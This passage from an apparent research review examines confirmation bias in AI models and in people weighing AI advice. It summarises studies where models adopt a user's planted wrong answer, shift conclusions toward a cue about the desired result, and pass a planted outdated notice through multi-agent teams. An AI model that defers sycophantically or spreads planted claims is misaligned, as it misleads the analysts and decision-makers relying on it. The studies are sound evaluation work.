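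The table compares two conditions. In one, the user only asked the question. In the other, the user also named the wrong author as the answer they believed was right, said they weren't sure, and asked the model to check. "Counter-evidence" means a document that supports the right author.

| Model | Accuracy lost after the wrong hint | Search found counter-evidence | Model opened counter-evidence | Wrong name given despite opening it |
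|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None detected | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% → 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 points | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 5% → 18% |
| GLM-5 | 21 points | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 1% → 25% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 22 points | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 23% → 45% |
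| Qwen3-Next | 34 points | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 2% → 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 points | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 1% → 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 19% → 12% |

(The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty answers for a fair comparison.)

The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong mainly in their searches. After the hint, 79 percent of Luna's queries contained the planted name, up from 14 percent, and a keyword search for a name returns documents that contain it. Qwen3-Next's searches still found counter-evidence in most worlds, but the model usually didn't open those documents. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax opened the counter-evidence about as often as before, but then gave the wrong name more often.

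The search failures may be due as much to the tool as to the models. When a user asks whether Maren Corvane wrote a book, even a fair-minded checker might search for "Maren Corvane". Xiao and Yu acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models prefer the planted answer or tend to repeat the user's words. Either way, the officer would get back a page of results supporting the original guess. A search engine that matches meanings might have brought up the other author as well.

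Luna's accuracy also rose the most when the user's guess was right, by 30.5 points. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, Luna's was at most about 70 percent without a hint, and so at most 26 percent after a wrong one. If nearly all of Luna's wrong answers were the planted name, it agreed with a wrong guess at least 74 percent of the time, and its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of no more than about 1.35. In the warehouse case, that would raise the probability of explosives from 31 percent to at most 38, but the commander would hear that an AI system had searched the files and confirmed the officer's view.

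### Which document comes first

A model can also pick up a hypothesis from the first document it sees. In another 200 worlds, Xiao and Yu fixed the first page of search results to contain one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. They swapped the order of the first two. Putting the document that supported the wrong answer first made nine of the ten models give that answer more often, by 8 points (GLM-5) to 66 points (MiniMax). Fable 5 had too many missing answers to determine the effect.

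Opus 5, which had ignored the planted name, gave the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often. When the wrong document came first, it opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58 runs, but it did in 43 percent of the other 142. So it could judge between the documents when it had read both, but it often stopped before reading both. The limit of three actions made this more likely, though it allowed one search and two documents.

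When the researchers instead gave each model all the evidence in full, order made a detectable difference only for Qwen3-Next. The models also no longer had to search, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. But it suggests that order matters mainly because a model that gathers its own evidence can stop too soon.

A third experiment is closer to a handover between analysts. Each model inherited a record of ten searches that had followed a dead end. Eight of the nine models tested were less likely to switch to a productive line of search than after an equally long record of neutral searches. For most, the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points, but Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell from 87 percent to 23.5 percent. In a separate comparison, describing the work as the model's own or as a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. A model that takes over someone else's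 file may therefore continue the same line of search.

### Why reading both sides did not reliably help

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions as possible remedies on six of the models, after planting the wrong name. One was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. The other was to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

| Model | Read both sides: change in opening counter-evidence | Read both sides: change in accuracy | Seek evidence against: change in opening counter-evidence | Seek evidence against: change in accuracy |
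|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +20 | +16.5 | +34 | +30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +21 | +21 | +39.5 | +40 |
| Qwen3-Next | +4 | +1.5 | +22.5 | +23 |
| GLM-5 | +0.5 | +11 | +1.5 | +30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +4 | −12.5 | +7 | −10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −2 | +0.5 | −1 |

All changes are in percentage points. Sonnet 4.6 had lost nothing to the wrong hint, so it had nothing to regain.

The first instruction is probably weak partly because it covers only the candidates a model has "seen". A model that has searched for one name may have seen only one candidate, so it can comply without finding another. The second instruction doesn't have this gap, and it recovered nearly all of Sol's loss.

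MiniMax had already been opening the counter-evidence in two thirds of the worlds and often gave the wrong name anyway, so more reading was unlikely to help. It is unclear why its accuracy fell. GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening almost the same number of documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used them. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory, but the results are a good reason not to judge an AI tool by whether it consulted opposing sources. A log of the documents GLM-5 opened would have looked much the same before and after it improved.

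### Models that test their own guesses

A model can also form a hypothesis itself. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had models play a game that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, that fit a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and learns whether each one fits. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player guesses "even numbers going up by two", then 8, 10, 12 will get a yes, and so will every other triple that fits the guess. Proposing 1, 2, 3, which doesn't fit the guess, also gets a yes, and that shows the guess is too narrow. Players who propose only triples that fit their guess can keep getting confirmations of a wrong rule.

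The models had up to 45 turns in each of 80 games. Of the eleven set-ups, the weakest (Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning) found 6 percent of the rules and the strongest (Gemini 2.5 Pro) found 73 percent. Set-ups that more often proposed triples contradicting their own guess tended to find more rules, as was true of Wason's human players. This is a correlation, and stronger models may be better at both. Proposing triples that fit a guess can help by exposing a guess that is too broad, but here the guesses tended to be too narrow because most of the hidden rules were broad.

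Prompts that psychologists had developed for people helped some models. With one, the player has to construct a triple opposite to the last one in some respect. With another, the player has to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The prompts raised the average share of rules found from 42 to 56 percent among the six set-ups that reason at length before answering. The two-rule prompt made three of the five other set-ups less successful.

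*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) examined whether models give up a conclusion when they should. Each conversation set out general rules about made-up things and then added one fact at a time. With real words, a conversation might state that birds fly and that Pip is a bird, then add that Pip is a penguin. After each fact, the model said whether the hypothesis still held. The "bias gap" is calculated from cases where the model had just answered yes. It is the model's accuracy when the new fact supported that answer minus its accuracy when the new fact overturned it.

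GPT-5.1 had a gap of 94 points on reasoning about general rules and their exceptions. When given a fact that should have changed its answer, it answered correctly only 3.5 percent of the time. GPT-5-mini and the standard version of Qwen3-32B each had a gap of 67 points, while three of the four Gemma 4 models had gaps under 10 points.

The gap alone does not prove confirmation bias, because a model that just repeated its last answer would have a gap of 100 points without weighing any evidence. The researchers also asked whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the hypothesis, which gives a better idea of what went wrong. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95 percent of the overturning facts as weakening the hypothesis, but changed its answer after only 20 percent of them. Perhaps it treated "weakened" as "less likely but still true", which would be sensible in everyday life but is wrong under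 the strict rules of this exercise. Even so, a briefing written this way would mention the contrary evidence but leave the conclusion unchanged.

### Old evidence that changes answers

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in a more natural setting, diagnosis. They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of about 26 observations each. After each observation, the model could wait for the next one or make one final choice among ten diagnoses. Three other AI models had marked the point in each case at which the evidence first ruled out every diagnosis but the right one. The nine models tested came from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families.

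To test the effect of repetition, Feng and colleagues inserted either a repeat of an earlier observation or irrelevant text at the same place in a case. Neither told the model anything new, so its next response should have been the same in both versions. It differed in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of the comparisons, depending on the model. This is a warning sign for any tool that reads a file in which one report appears several times. But it doesn't prove that the models counted evidence twice, because a different response isn't necessarily a more confident one, and the irrelevant text may have caused some of the differences.

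The order of the evidence had a larger effect. The researchers shuffled only the observations before the marked point, so a model that reached that point had received the same facts in either order. The outcome still changed in 29 to 53 percent of cases. This was partly because models sometimes stopped early, and a model that answers after ten observations has seen different facts in the two orders. But outcomes also differed in pairs where the model had waited for all the shuffled evidence, even though it then gave the ten diagnoses nearly the same probabilities in both orders.

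Feng and colleagues also wrote weak and strong versions of a misleading observation that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis. When they inserted these early, the strong version lowered final accuracy by up to 27 points more than the weak one, and later evidence did not fully undo the shift. Even after the marked point, when the case was already settled, a misleading observation could shift a model towards the wrong disease.

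### What extended reasoning changes

Many models can now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and readers might expect this to fix such problems. Three of the studies ran the same model, Qwen3-32B, with and without this reasoning.

| Task and measure | Without extended reasoning | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rules found (Jhaveri and colleagues) | 33% | 41% |
| Proposed triples that contradicted the model's own guess (same study) | 33% | 12% |
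| Bias gap on rules and exceptions (Sadhu and colleagues) | 67 points | 1 point |
| Diagnoses given before the evidence was sufficient (Feng and colleagues) | 35% | almost 100% |
| Accuracy of the diagnoses given (same study) | 59% | 14% |

Extended reasoning nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias in the belief-revision task but made its judgement much worse in the diagnosis task. A speculative explanation is that the belief-revision task gives the model everything it needs and asks what follows, so more reasoning helps. In the diagnosis task, it is often right to wait, and reasoning at length about incomplete evidence may lead the model to answer too soon. All seven models that Feng and colleagues tested with extended reasoning answered too early in at least 94 percent of cases. Extended reasoning does not always help with belief revision either, as GPT-5-mini used it and still had a 67-point gap.

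"Use a reasoning model" is therefore poor general advice for an intelligence service. Such a model may help once all the reports are in, but do harm while they are still arriving.

### Pleasing the user or keeping a belief

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, can look like confirmation bias. If the officer suggests explosives and the tool argues for that hypothesis, the tool may be deferring to the officer, or it may have adopted the hypothesis as its own. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to remove either the user's opinion or the prior belief.

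In the studies by Jhaveri and colleagues and by Sadhu and colleagues, the answer each model favoured was its own. Nobody had given an opinion or expressed a wish for that answer to be true, so sycophancy is an unlikely explanation. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave fourteen models the same simulated data on hospital mergers and prices, and varied only a cue about which result would be welcome. The models shifted their conclusions towards that result even though nobody had asserted it was true, and those most accurate without a cue were often among the most easily swayed.

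| Study | Where the favoured answer came from | Could the model have been pleasing a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Yu, planted name | The user's stated belief | Yes |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | The model's own guess | Unlikely |
| Sadhu and colleagues | The model's previous answer | Unlikely |
| Allen and Peterson | A cue about the desired result | Yes, and the test was designed to detect this |

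The planted names could have worked in either way, or through simple trust, since a user who names an author may well know something. Xiao and Yu also asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, which had smaller and less consistent effects. This difference does not clearly point to sycophancy, because the models started with different hypotheses in the two conditions. A model that has no information about an invented book can hardly guess the same wrong author that the user named. A cleaner test would give the model the same wrong name each time, once as the user's belief and once as its own earlier note.

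Designing the tool to hide the officer's opinion from the model should reduce sycophancy, but it would do nothing about a hypothesis the model formed from the first document it opened.

### How a false claim becomes a consensus

AI models often work in sequence or as a team, reading what others have written. One model can in principle catch another's mistake, but it can also pass the mistake on. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) track how a single false claim spreads. They say that a model has adopted the claim when its output states the claim or depends on it. "Coverage" is the average probability, across all the models, that a model has adopted the claim. The team has reached a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

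Their mathematical model of the process starts with a map of who reads whose output. In each round, every model that has adopted the claim gets one chance to pass it to each of its readers, and succeeds with probability β (beta). If a reader has three colleagues who have all adopted the claim and β is 0.4, the chance that none of them passes it on is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The reader therefore picks it up with a probability of 78 percent, compared with 40 percent if it had only one such colleague. A model can also drop the claim, by forgetting it or correcting itself, with probability δ (delta). Together these give the rule for each round:

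probability next round = (1 − δ) × probability now + (1 − probability now) × chance of picking it up

With δ at 0.1, a reader that starts at zero has a 78 percent chance of having adopted the claim after one round and an 87 percent chance after two. The formula treats the three colleagues as three separate chances to persuade, even if all of them are repeating one seed. This may accurately describe what models do, but forming beliefs this way double counts the evidence, so one report looks like several.

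Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a small error to grow. It tends to grow if β, multiplied by the spectral radius of the table of connections, is greater than δ. The spectral radius is the size of the table's largest eigenvalue, and it measures how densely the models are connected. It is 4 for five models that all read one another, 2 for a manager who exchanges messages with four workers, and 0 for a one-way chain, where no message returns to an earlier model. The condition therefore implies that an error in a chain should never grow. Yet when the researchers put a random codeword into a chain of five models, it reached 92 percent coverage, because an error can spread down a chain without multiplying if each model passes it on. Most intelligence work is organised roughly as a chain, so the condition would give false reassurance there.

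The rest of the mathematical model closely matched the spread of the codeword, but this was to be expected with two adjustable numbers and only four data points per layout. The paper presents the growth condition as a rough guide, not a calibrated predictor.

Their experiments are more informative. They built teams of three or four models in six widely used software frameworks and gave one team member a plausible but outdated notice about where to find some data. In five of the frameworks, every model came to rely on the notice in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89 percent of the models did. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not stop the spread. In the two frameworks with a central manager, a notice given to the manager reached everyone, whereas one given to a worker reached only 10 percent of the team in LangGraph and 16 percent in CrewAI. An AI tool that summarises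 reports for a whole staff is in the same position as the manager.

These rates are probably higher than an ordinary mistake would produce. The notice was in the model's standing instructions, which models are trained to follow, and it resembled the kind of stale record that nobody in the Minab case had reason to doubt. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it seldom reached the finished product, although in one combination of framework and task it did in 47 percent of runs. The researchers name the frameworks but not the language model they ran, so it is hard to know whether current models would do better.

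They also report that late corrections face more resistance. Their evidence is that more contaminated rounds had accumulated before later corrections (3.9 at the sixth step, compared with 1.0 at the second). But a later correction follows more contaminated rounds almost by definition. The count measures how much work would need redoing and doesn't show whether the models accepted the correction.

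### When models can see what others chose

Models in the framework experiments read one another's work, but those in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) were shown only a running count of earlier choices. The study copies a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, and some could see how often others had downloaded each one. Each of 13 models played thousands of listeners with different ages and tastes. Each simulated listener saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some decided alone, some saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and some also saw the songs ranked by that number.

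Seeing counts shifted every model's recommendations away from what it had chosen alone. For 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 listeners then predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to listeners who had decided alone. When the models also saw a ranking, this held for all 13. Eight parallel runs with the same songs could therefore produce quite different hits.

Several things changed the size of the effect:

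| Condition | Effect on herding |
|---|---|
| Songs ranked by popularity | Stronger in 12 of 13 models |
| Model reasons before answering | Recommendations moved less than half as far on average |
| Higher score on a general capability index | Weaker, most clearly when songs were ranked |
| Each listener examines 12 songs instead of four | Weaker, but still present |
| Less randomness in the model's output | No overall reduction |

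Five of the models reason before answering. In the song rankings, four of them (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5) strayed less than every non-reasoning model, and GPT-5 nano was the exception. The non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, three sizes of Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next.

Human crowds in the original experiment tended to correct themselves. In 15 of 16 groups, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. The models showed no consistent trend like this. However, the people listened to the music and could sample as many songs as they liked, while the models read lyrics. Hashemi and colleagues accept that only a matched experiment with people could settle whether models herd more than people do.

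There is also no right answer to which song is best, and popularity is a fair thing to consider when recommending one. Analysts who think a building holds explosives can be wrong, however many of them agree. The song experiment also measured choices rather than confidence, so it is closer to the queue at the two restaurants than to a confirmation cascade. The framework experiments have the same limitation, because they recorded whether each model relied on the claim but not whether the fourth model was more confident in it than the first.

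In the experiment, separate groups of 720 simulated listeners produced almost identical rankings when each listener decided alone, because all of them were the same model. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore not independent confirmation, since the copies can share the same errors, as sensors of the same type can.

### From invented documents to real cases

None of these studies used intelligence reports, and most used simplified, artificial material. It is not obvious whether this makes the models look better or worse than they would in real use. Real analysts' tools can take more than eight actions and have better search engines, which should help models like Luna. But real reports are much longer than one sentence and rarely come in balanced sets. A model that misuses a one-sentence document may do worse with forty pages, and if nobody has written down the contrary evidence,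 telling the model to search for it will not help.

Clinical cases are closer to real analysis. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models asked for test results one at a time over three rounds. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partly right, its final diagnosis was still not fully right 66 percent of the time. The researchers interpret this as anchoring. But the last round also required a more exact answer, including the molecular subtype, and 51 percent of the diagnoses that had started out correct also fell short of that standard. Only the 15-point difference could be due to the bad start, and some of that must come from harder cases producing worse first answers.

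Their figures on information-seeking are stronger. Models that obtained more of the available results were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69). The models obtained about 57 percent of the available results in the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, when they often asked for one or two items and then committed to an answer. Yet among the 17 models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, 91 percent of the assessments passed a threshold for high-quality clinical reasoning, so an operator who judged these models by their explanations would rarely have noticed that they had stopped asking for results.

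Some evidence suggests that the results of artificial tests carry over to some extent. Qwen3-Next, which lost 34 points when given a planted name, corrected only one of its 14 wrong first diagnoses in the cancer cases. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own, and its successor, Opus 5, was among the models that a planted name did not mislead. This evidence is weak because it covers very few diagnoses and only two model families.

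Newer models may still have this problem. The studies cover models up to the summer of 2026, but none of the strongest ones on the market at the end of that year. Among the models studied, the more capable ones herded less over songs but were often easier to sway with a cue about the desired result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 belong to the same generation, but a wrong hint lowered one model's score by 42 points and had no measurable effect on the other's. A service that wants to know how its own tool behaves would have to give it a wrong hypothesis and check how it responds.

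## How people weigh AI advice that agrees or disagrees with them

An AI tool's answer affects a decision only through the person who reads it, and that person often already has a view. Suppose the briefing officer in the warehouse case suspects explosives before opening the tool's summary. If the summary supports that suspicion, the officer may become more confident than the summary justifies. If it suggests that the building is only used to sell fertiliser, the officer may reconsider or decide that the tool has missed something.

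Warnings about military AI mostly concern automation bias. Experiments have found it, but they have also found people rejecting good advice from machines. One possible explanation is that people accept advice that fits their view and resist advice that doesn't.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists study this with the judge-advisor design. A participant, the "judge", gives a first answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the participant moved towards the advice:

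weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If an officer puts the chance of explosives at 30 percent, the tool estimates 70 percent and the officer settles on 40, the officer has moved 10 points across a 40-point gap and given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the officer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the officer adopted it. When the answers are categories, such as "fighter" and "airliner", researchers count how often people change their minds.

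Neither measure works when the advice matches a participant's first answer. The formula divides by zero, and a participant who accepts the advice has no answer to change. Only the participant's confidence can change, so researchers who don't ask about confidence will miss the effect that matters most in a confirmation cascade.

Researchers need to know how accurate AI advice is, and how well people would do without it, before they can say that people give it too much or too little weight.

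### Wrong advice that people followed

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, provides striking evidence of over-reliance. The details here come from Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

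| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures also show that a person's agreement with an AI can add little evidence that the AI is right. Inexperienced radiologists agreed with a right suggestion about 80 percent of the time. They may have agreed with a wrong one just as often, if all their mistakes matched the suggestion. Their agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a surgeon told that both the AI and the radiologist saw cancer would learn nothing from the radiologist's agreement. For the most experienced group, the ratio was at least 1.5.

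The problem is probably less serious in real screening, where AI systems make far fewer mistakes than the experiment's 12 in 40 and patients depend on the radiologists' ratings. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have been wrong without one.

An unaided baseline can matter a great deal, as Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) show in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, chosen to be hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56 percent of the time if the doctor could see it, and 39 percent of the time if not. So the display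 accounts for at most 17 points, and even that difference could be due to chance. The doctors and the software often made the same mistake independently, which also means that their agreement on a hard case is weaker evidence than it seems. (With the assistant, doctors more often included the right diagnosis among their top three, by 75 percent to 62. One author's affiliation is the company that makes it.)

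Training in the use of AI does not reliably protect people from its errors. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The physicians could choose whether to consult a language model's suggestions on six written cases, and for some physicians the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

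In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice.

A tool can also mislead by failing to flag something. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. They seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as reassurance, much as some Central Command staff reportedly relied on Maven to warn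 them of outdated records before the Minab strike. The study was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that counting only a tool's wrong recommendations will understate the harm it can do.

### Advice that people refused

Physicians can also fail to benefit from a model that is better than they are. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through six difficult written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not measure why physicians benefited so little, but Goh and colleagues suggested that they might have anchored on their first diagnosis and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, or might have prompted the model badly.

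The best-known military evidence against automation bias is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross found no evidence of such bias. According to the abstract, reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they built a close replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

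These results count against the idea that soldiers will approve anything a computer recommends. They are weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, in the sense of trusting a machine less than its accuracy warrants, because a soldier could reasonably trust an unfamiliar program less than a trained colleague, especially when a mistake would kill bystanders. Willingness to approve doesn't show whether people can tell a sound recommendation from a bad one, so it is unclear whether the extra detail improved anyone's judgement. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust in a system without helping people spot its errors. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

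Accounts from the war in Gaza suggest the opposite. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers cited by Fortune (2024) described Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how closely they resembled militants. At one point its list reportedly held 37,000 names. The officers said they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the person was a man, although they knew the system was right only 90 percent of the time. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that commanders had decided how much uncertainty to accept.

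The experiment and the officers' accounts could both be accurate. A participant considering a single strike has time to doubt the software, but an officer with thousands of names may not. And if commanders tell officers to accept the list, their quick approval reflects that policy and is weak evidence of how much they trust machines.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment in the judge-advisor form. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually then offered an identification, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still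 in training. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

The clearest results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, and the public 18 percent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent, compared with 4.6), but hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. The public barely responded to either the description of testing or whether the adviser was said to be an AI or a human. The description of testing had no connection with accuracy in this experiment, but in real life it is sensible to put more trust in a tested system.

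Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets' greater skill may also explain it, since people who can identify an aircraft themselves have less need of advice. Cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, which is close to chance. The adjustment for practice scores makes this explanation less likely but may not capture the whole difference in skill. The cadets were also volunteers who had not yet commanded anyone in combat.

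The experiment's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of the cadets' trials and 45 percent of the public's, far more often than they followed wrong advice. The analysis is supposed to cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44 percent of those rounds came with AI advice. That makes about 519 trials with advice of any kind, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If it does, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected correct advice.

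If so, the 44 percent does not measure aversion. The figures for wrong advice would still be usable, but they would understate how often people adopted the AI's answer when it contradicted theirs, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had no reason to switch.

Differences between people may also explain some of the disagreement among studies. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other demographic traits, and sceptics caught more errors. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they flagged. An analyst who has to justify every disagreement with a tool in writing may likewise disagree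 less, whatever they think of the tool.

### When the advice fits

If people judge advice by whether it fits what they already believe, their attitudes to machines only partly explain how they respond to AI advice. The same officer could then appear gullible in an experiment where the AI agrees with them and distrustful in one where it disagrees.

The shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows why the two explanations are easy to confuse. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, mistook the airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own judgement.

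Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion. But a crew that already expected an attack might have rejected the same correction from a human lookout. To distinguish distrust of machines from confirmation bias, we would need to know whether the crew also doubted the system's readings when they suggested an attack, as a crew that distrusted machines would have.

Researchers can separate these possibilities by controlling whether the advice agrees with the person receiving it. In *What's the Difference* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people in an online experiment each read eight short descriptions of symptoms. For each case, they chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and listened to a recorded AI recommendation. The recommendation agreed with their choice in half the cases and named a different diagnosis in the rest. Participants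 then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

| | AI agreed | AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before and after | 4.46 → 5.42 | 4.42 → 4.34 |
| Average time to the final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

The participants in the first row gave up their own diagnosis almost half the time when a machine contradicted it, though they had no particular reason to trust the machine. This counts against the idea that people simply resist advice that contradicts them. However, these were lay people judging invented cases, so they may have had little attachment to their first answer. The family doctors in the English experiments, who had more knowledge to rely on, were less likely to change a diagnosis the more confident they had been in it.

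Röthlingshöfer and colleagues base their case for confirmation bias mainly on the second row, where agreement raised confidence by almost a point and disagreement hardly lowered it. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who changed their diagnosis were rating their confidence in a different one the second time.

Even a perfectly rational person could show this pattern. Suppose the officer is 60 percent sure that the warehouse holds explosives, and the tool's answer has a likelihood ratio of 4 in either direction. If the tool agrees, the officer's confidence rises to 86 percent. If it disagrees, the probability of explosives falls to 27 percent, so the officer should switch to "no explosives" and be 73 percent sure of that. In both cases the officer is more confident in the final answer than in the first one.

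Participants who kept their diagnosis provide a better comparison because they rated the same diagnosis twice. Their ratings fell by 0.36 points after the AI disagreed, compared with the gain of nearly a point after it agreed. This suggests that people give agreement more weight than disagreement, although the participants who kept their diagnosis after disagreement may also have been those who trusted the AI least.

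Earlier work, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues summarise, supports the same conclusion. Kappes and colleagues (2020) let people adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them, and participants took account of how strongly a partner felt only when the partner agreed. Yaniv and colleagues (2009) found that people gain confidence even from redundant opinions that agree with theirs, which is the double counting behind a confirmation cascade. The same thing happens when experts receive AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) showed pathologists an AI estimate of how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI repeated a pathologist's own mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, an effect they call "false confirmation".

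### When the AI supplies the first view

A person with no view may adopt the AI's and then look for evidence to support it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied whether people can check the answers of a model that knows more than they do. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In one study, participants read long answers from a version of GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. One group also received guidance from the model on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

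If the briefing officer researches the tool's answer and becomes more confident in it, that added confidence may therefore be weak evidence that the answer is right. The participants may have searched for whatever the model had told them, as the GPT-5.6 models did with the planted author's name, or they may have found websites with the same mistake. Either way, the research felt like an independent check and made them more confident in false answers.

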